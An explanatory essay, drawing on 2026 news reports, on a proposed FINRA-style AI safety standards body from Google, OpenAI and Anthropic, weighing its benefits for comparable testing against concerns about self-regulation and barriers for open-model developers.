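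The AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The companies had first wanted to work with the government, but a draft executive order stalled after opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

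There is a reasonable case for such a body. The companies have much of the technical expertise, and they could agree on definitions faster than Congress could pass a law. They could also settle important details that legislators are unlikely to address, such as whether an attack success rate counts attempts or scenarios. If the three companies used the same definitions in their next system cards, readers would benefit even without enforcement.

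The main objection is that the companies would write the rules for their own audits. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that Bill Gates has called self-regulation "not enough for AI" and that the plan doesn't yet specify any enforcement powers. FINRA is also an imperfect precedent, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it. Fortune (2026) argues for the FRONTIER Act instead, because it would place verification outside the labs and create a market for independent experts.

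李 reports that some people in the industry fear the body could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. Meta and many open-model developers would probably not be in the first round of evaluations, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

The most important open question for comparability is whether the body will run tests itself. According to 李, the working group was still debating this in September, along with how to divide the work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models. A body that only certifies auditors could make each company's figures more trustworthy. To make them comparable, it would also have to choose a common test, keep the questions secret from its members and publish the results even when a member did badly.
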